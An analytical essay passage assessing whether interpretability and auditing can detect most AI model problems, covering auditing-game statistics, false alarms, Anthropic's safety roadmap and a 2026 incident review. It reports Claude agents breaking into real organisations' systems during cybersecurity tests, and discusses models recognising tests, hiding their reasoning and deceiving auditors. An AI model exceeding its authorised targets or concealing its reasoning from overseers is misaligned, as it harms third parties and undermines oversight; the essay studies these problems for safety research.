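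The lowest rate that a perfect record supports is the one at which *p*ⁿ = 0.05, or *p* = 0.05^(1/*n*). To find how many games a given rate requires, rearrange this as *n* = ln 0.05 / ln *p* and round up. For a rate of 95 per cent, that is −2.996 / −0.0513 = 58.4, so the auditors need 59 games:

| Perfect record | Detection rate supported with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 55% |
| 14 of 14 | 81% |
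| 29 of 29 | 90% |
| 59 of 59 | 95% |
| 299 of 299 | 99% |

The games have to be different, not repeated runs of the same one. AuditBench has 14 behaviours, so finding all of them would support a detection rate of only about 81 per cent, and its investigator was far from finding them all.

A single miss makes the test considerably longer. The auditors would need to win seven of eight games to support a rate above 50 per cent, or 92 of 93 to support one above 95 per cent. Confirming that a mediocre tool detects "most" problems takes even more games. If its true rate were 60 per cent, researchers would need more than 150 games for an 80 per cent chance of showing that the rate was above half.

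### Why a perfect record might mislead

The calculation assumes that the games are a random sample of the problems the tool will face, but real auditing games are not. Red teams choose defects that they can describe and know how to train into a model, and this training may leave traces that a naturally occurring defect would not.

Suppose 40 per cent of real problems resemble those in the games. If auditors find all of these and a tenth of the rest, their overall detection rate is 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 10, or 46 per cent. They could win 59 out of 59 games and still miss most of the problems in real models. More games of the same kind would give a more precise detection rate for problems like those in the games, but would not show how often auditors find the others.

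Researchers could reduce this difficulty by using defects that people discovered after a model's release. They would give the model to auditors who had not heard about the defect and see whether the auditors found it. These defects would be real, but someone would already have noticed them, probably from the model's behaviour, so the sample would leave out the hidden defects that interpretability is most needed for.

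### False alarms

A high detection rate is also compatible with a tool that is usually wrong when it raises an alarm. Suppose a tool detects 90 per cent of defective models and gives a false alarm on 10 per cent of sound ones. If 5 per cent of models are defective, then among 1,000 models:

- 50 are defective, and the tool raises an alarm on 45 of them.
- 950 are sound, and the tool raises an alarm on 95 of them.

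Only 45 of the 140 alarms, or about 32 per cent, are correct. In an auditing game where half the models were defective, 90 per cent of the same tool's alarms would be correct. The percentage is lower here because defects are rarer, so a larger share of the alarms come from sound models.

An alarm raises the probability of a defect from 5 to only 32 per cent, but it can still be useful if auditors have a good way to check it. The absence of an alarm lowers the probability to about 0.6 per cent. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 1 per cent would make about 83 per cent of alarms correct.

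A company also checks each model for many possible defects. With 20 separate checks, each with a 10 per cent chance of a false alarm, a model with no defects would set off at least one alarm 88 per cent of the time. Auditors who followed up every alarm would investigate nearly every model, and a company under pressure to release a model might start to ignore the alarms.

The sample-size calculation applies to false alarms too. Auditors would need to examine 59 sound models without flagging any to support a claim that the false-alarm rate is below 5 per cent. The game Anthropic described in January 2026 included two benign models. If auditors cleared both, the false-alarm rate could still be as high as 78 per cent. Researchers would also have to be sure that the sound models had no natural defects, which is the kind of assurance the audit is meant to provide.

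### Nanda's argument about reliability

Soon after Amodei's essay appeared, Neel Nanda argued in a personal essay, *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI*, that current research is unlikely to produce highly reliable ways of checking superintelligent systems. He had previously believed that interpretability was the only realistic way to check them reliably. That idea is attractive because a deceptive model can write whatever people want to read, but faking its internal computations seems much harder.

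Nanda objects that this is a double standard, because interpretability has weaknesses as basic as those of behavioural tests. Its tools miss features and leave errors, and researchers have no known answer to check their results against. He also thinks that models contain a "long tail" of messy rules and special cases alongside their cleaner mechanisms. He guesses that deception is one of the cleaner mechanisms, but he isn't sure. Even if it is, researchers who find no such mechanism have to decide whether explaining 90, 99 or 99.99 per cent of the model is enough to rule one out.

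Nanda uses "highly reliable" to mean something like a 99.9 per cent chance of stopping a catastrophe. By the calculation above, auditors would need to win 2,995 different games in a row to support a detection rate that high, and the games would still have to resemble the real danger.

His alternative is to combine several imperfect safeguards. A probe that needs little compute could monitor every conversation and pass suspicious ones to a slower, more accurate check. Interpretability could help auditors deceive a model about whether it is being tested, or suggest explanations for strange behaviour that they then confirm by other means. It can help without being more accurate than behavioural testing, provided that it makes different mistakes. Suppose behavioural tests miss 30 per cent of dangerous models and an interpretability tool misses 50 per cent. Together they miss only 15 per cent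 if their mistakes are independent, but still miss 30 per cent if the tool catches only models that the tests already catch.

Nanda's argument is a weaker objection to the 2027 goal than the essay's title suggests. A tool that finds 60 per cent of problems would satisfy one reading of "most" but fall far short of his standard. He also writes mainly about systems much more capable than people, and acknowledges that Amodei did not explicitly claim interpretability was the only reliable approach. But the lack of known answers affects the 2027 goal just as much.

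Nanda is not very confident in his forecast. A large number of AI researchers might find methods that he can't anticipate, and he thinks this could plausibly happen before superintelligence arrives.

One reader agreed with Amodei but worried about what would happen if interpretability succeeded, partly because a model might learn to hide its computations. Amodei had anticipated a similar problem. He compares interpretability to a held-out test set, which researchers use to check a model on examples it was not trained on. He advises companies to be very hesitant to train production models directly on interpretability results, and not to use the results too often to guide changes to training. Either practice gradually teaches the model to pass the check, so a detection rate measured before such training might be too high afterwards.

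Another reader who replied to *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* suggested more limited uses for interpretability, such as checking whether a model's written reasoning matches its internal reasoning, or detecting secret communication between AI systems. The reader thought that making models somewhat safer in these ways could help speed up later research.

### From detecting most problems to adding "meaningful signal"

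Anthropic's later commitments are more modest than Amodei's goal. The third version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, took effect on 24 February. For AI that could greatly accelerate research, the policy includes a plan to carry out systematic alignment assessments, "meaningfully incorporating mechanistic interpretability", and to test the auditing methods adversarially. The plan does not specify how many problems the assessments should find.

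The policy also requires a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals that Anthropic describes as "not hard commitments". Anthropic's *Previous goals*, an archive of the roadmap, preserves the alignment goal as the company set it on 19 February, with a target date of 1 October 2026. The parts that concern interpretability were:

- Alignment assessments would include findings from interpretability research.
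- Anthropic would aim to use interpretability to produce "meaningful signal beyond behavioral methods alone".
- It would test its methods on intentionally misaligned models, and thoroughly challenge the arguments that its own models were safe.

Anthropic would assess any significantly more capable model before releasing it to the public. It could allow temporary use of models used only inside the company before completing the assessment.

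Producing a meaningful signal is a much lower standard than detecting most problems. One important finding that behavioural tests had missed could be enough, and the discovery that Claude sometimes suspected it was being tested without saying so arguably qualifies. Unlike Amodei's wording, though, the lower standard separates what interpretability adds from what auditors would have learned anyway.

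Anthropic was only moderately confident that it would achieve the interpretability parts of the goal, but highly confident about the rest. It warned that there might not be enough time to apply interpretability to a new model before release. It said it had done several limited exercises to challenge its arguments, but would need to do more to call the work thorough. A revision in July changed only the rules for updating Claude's constitution, the public document that describes how Anthropic wants the model to behave.

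On 19 October, 18 days after the target date, Anthropic retired the goal "in its current form". It said that interpretability had become an important part of its alignment assessments and that all recent system cards included interpretability evidence. It had tested its arguments on intentionally misaligned models and published the findings, but "not as extensively as we had intended". Anthropic set no replacement goal that day, saying it was still considering which alignment goals would be most effective, but it planned to keep the published constitution up to date.

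Anthropic's results were mixed. It used interpretability in its assessments, as it said it would, but did less of the testing that could show how well those assessments work. Measuring progress towards the 2027 goal would require the same testing.

Anthropic closed another goal on the same day with a more definite result. It had aimed to build an internal method of finding jailbreaks at least as good as the combined efforts of the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic compared the two on eight questions and three generations of its safety classifiers. The automated system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 combinations and matched it in the other. Anthropic was able to mark this goal as completed because it had chosen a comparison in advance, whereas the alignment goal had no number to reach.

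Finding jailbreaks is easier to score because a jailbreak either works or doesn't. But Anthropic could have set a target for the alignment goal, such as finding a certain share of the defects in intentionally misaligned models with a limited number of false alarms.

Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research group GovAI, had pointed out that Anthropic sets its own goals and judges its own progress. They still considered the roadmap valuable, because specific public goals make it easier to see how realistic the company's plans are. The retired goal supports both points, since outsiders can read what Anthropic intended and see that it fell short, but have only the company's own account of how far.

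### What Anthropic claims about problems it has not found

In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, Anthropic argues that severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely" to be present without its knowledge, though it does not express this as a detection rate. It supports this with four weaker claims, each based on different evidence. It considers such misalignment unlikely given its experience with earlier models, and unlikely given its alignment assessment. Its experiments with deliberately adversarial training and the way it trained the models in question each support only a rating of "somewhat unlikely".

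Several moderately strong reasons can together justify a stronger conclusion if no single cause could make them all wrong. Evaluation awareness might be such a cause here, because a model that recognises tests could mislead the alignment assessment, and earlier models might have misled Anthropic in the same way. Anthropic lists among the report's limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

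The claim also covers much less than "most model problems". It leaves out minor faults, and Anthropic deals separately with severe misalignment that appears only in particular circumstances. Anthropic argues that the expected harm from such misalignment is low, which could be true even if auditors missed many cases, but warns that some forms may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects.

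### How Anthropic found the 2026 incidents

Anthropic found some serious problems by searching transcripts, the records of what its models wrote and did. These included incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Willison (2026) notes that the earliest of the three incidents disclosed on 30 July had happened in April, so they had gone unnoticed for up to three months.

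Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company's first search, in which AI agents searched roughly 141,000 transcripts, missed a set of test runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found these runs in August while preparing transcripts for METR. They contained a fourth incident, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 and had happened in January, about seven months earlier.

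Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents, but no others as serious. Nearly all the flagged transcripts therefore contained no incident that serious, as expected when such incidents are so rare. The method was workable because Claude could check millions of transcripts. The second search gives some reassurance that few similar incidents remain undetected, although it again relied on a model recognising them from the transcripts.

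Whether the incidents count against Anthropic's detection of "model problems" depends on what the phrase means. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) attributes them to a failure of operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had described both faults in earlier system cards, so it had detected the tendencies but not noticed when they led to attacks on real systems. Finding a tendency is only part of an audit, which should also show how much harm the tendency might cause.

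Anthropic investigated the fourth incident partly by questioning the model. According to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’*, the model answered 79 per cent of the time that the target had been built for the exercise, and 21 per cent that it was a real machine but still part of the exercise. It never answered that the machine probably belonged to an unrelated organisation, a possibility it had considered in only 1 per cent of its blocks of reasoning during the attack. This suggests a genuine mistake, but the evidence is limited to what the model wrote in its answers and reasoning. Its activations might help to show whether it had recognised the danger without writing about it.

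### The interpretability team's priorities in December 2026

Anthropic appears not to have published a test of the 2027 goal or a score against it. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), published on 3 December, is the most relevant later statement. It reports that the team had long concentrated on fully understanding neural networks by breaking them into interpretable parts, but over the previous year had moved substantially towards research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

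One of its priorities is to detect misalignment that models do not put into words. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than its predecessor's. If this continues, transcript searches like those that found the 2026 incidents may miss more. They could still reveal that a model had attacked a real system, but not necessarily that it was considering an attack, or why it carried one out.

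Another priority is to find the causes of misbehaviour that people have already noticed, which Lindsey says includes the team's work on the cybersecurity incidents. A good explanation could help Anthropic correct a fault and recognise it in later models, but it would not increase the share of problems that auditors find unless the same fault recurs.

The monitoring work is therefore closer to Amodei's goal. Research that becomes useful 6 to 18 months after Lindsey's post would do so between June 2027 and June 2028, so some of it could miss even an end-of-2027 deadline.
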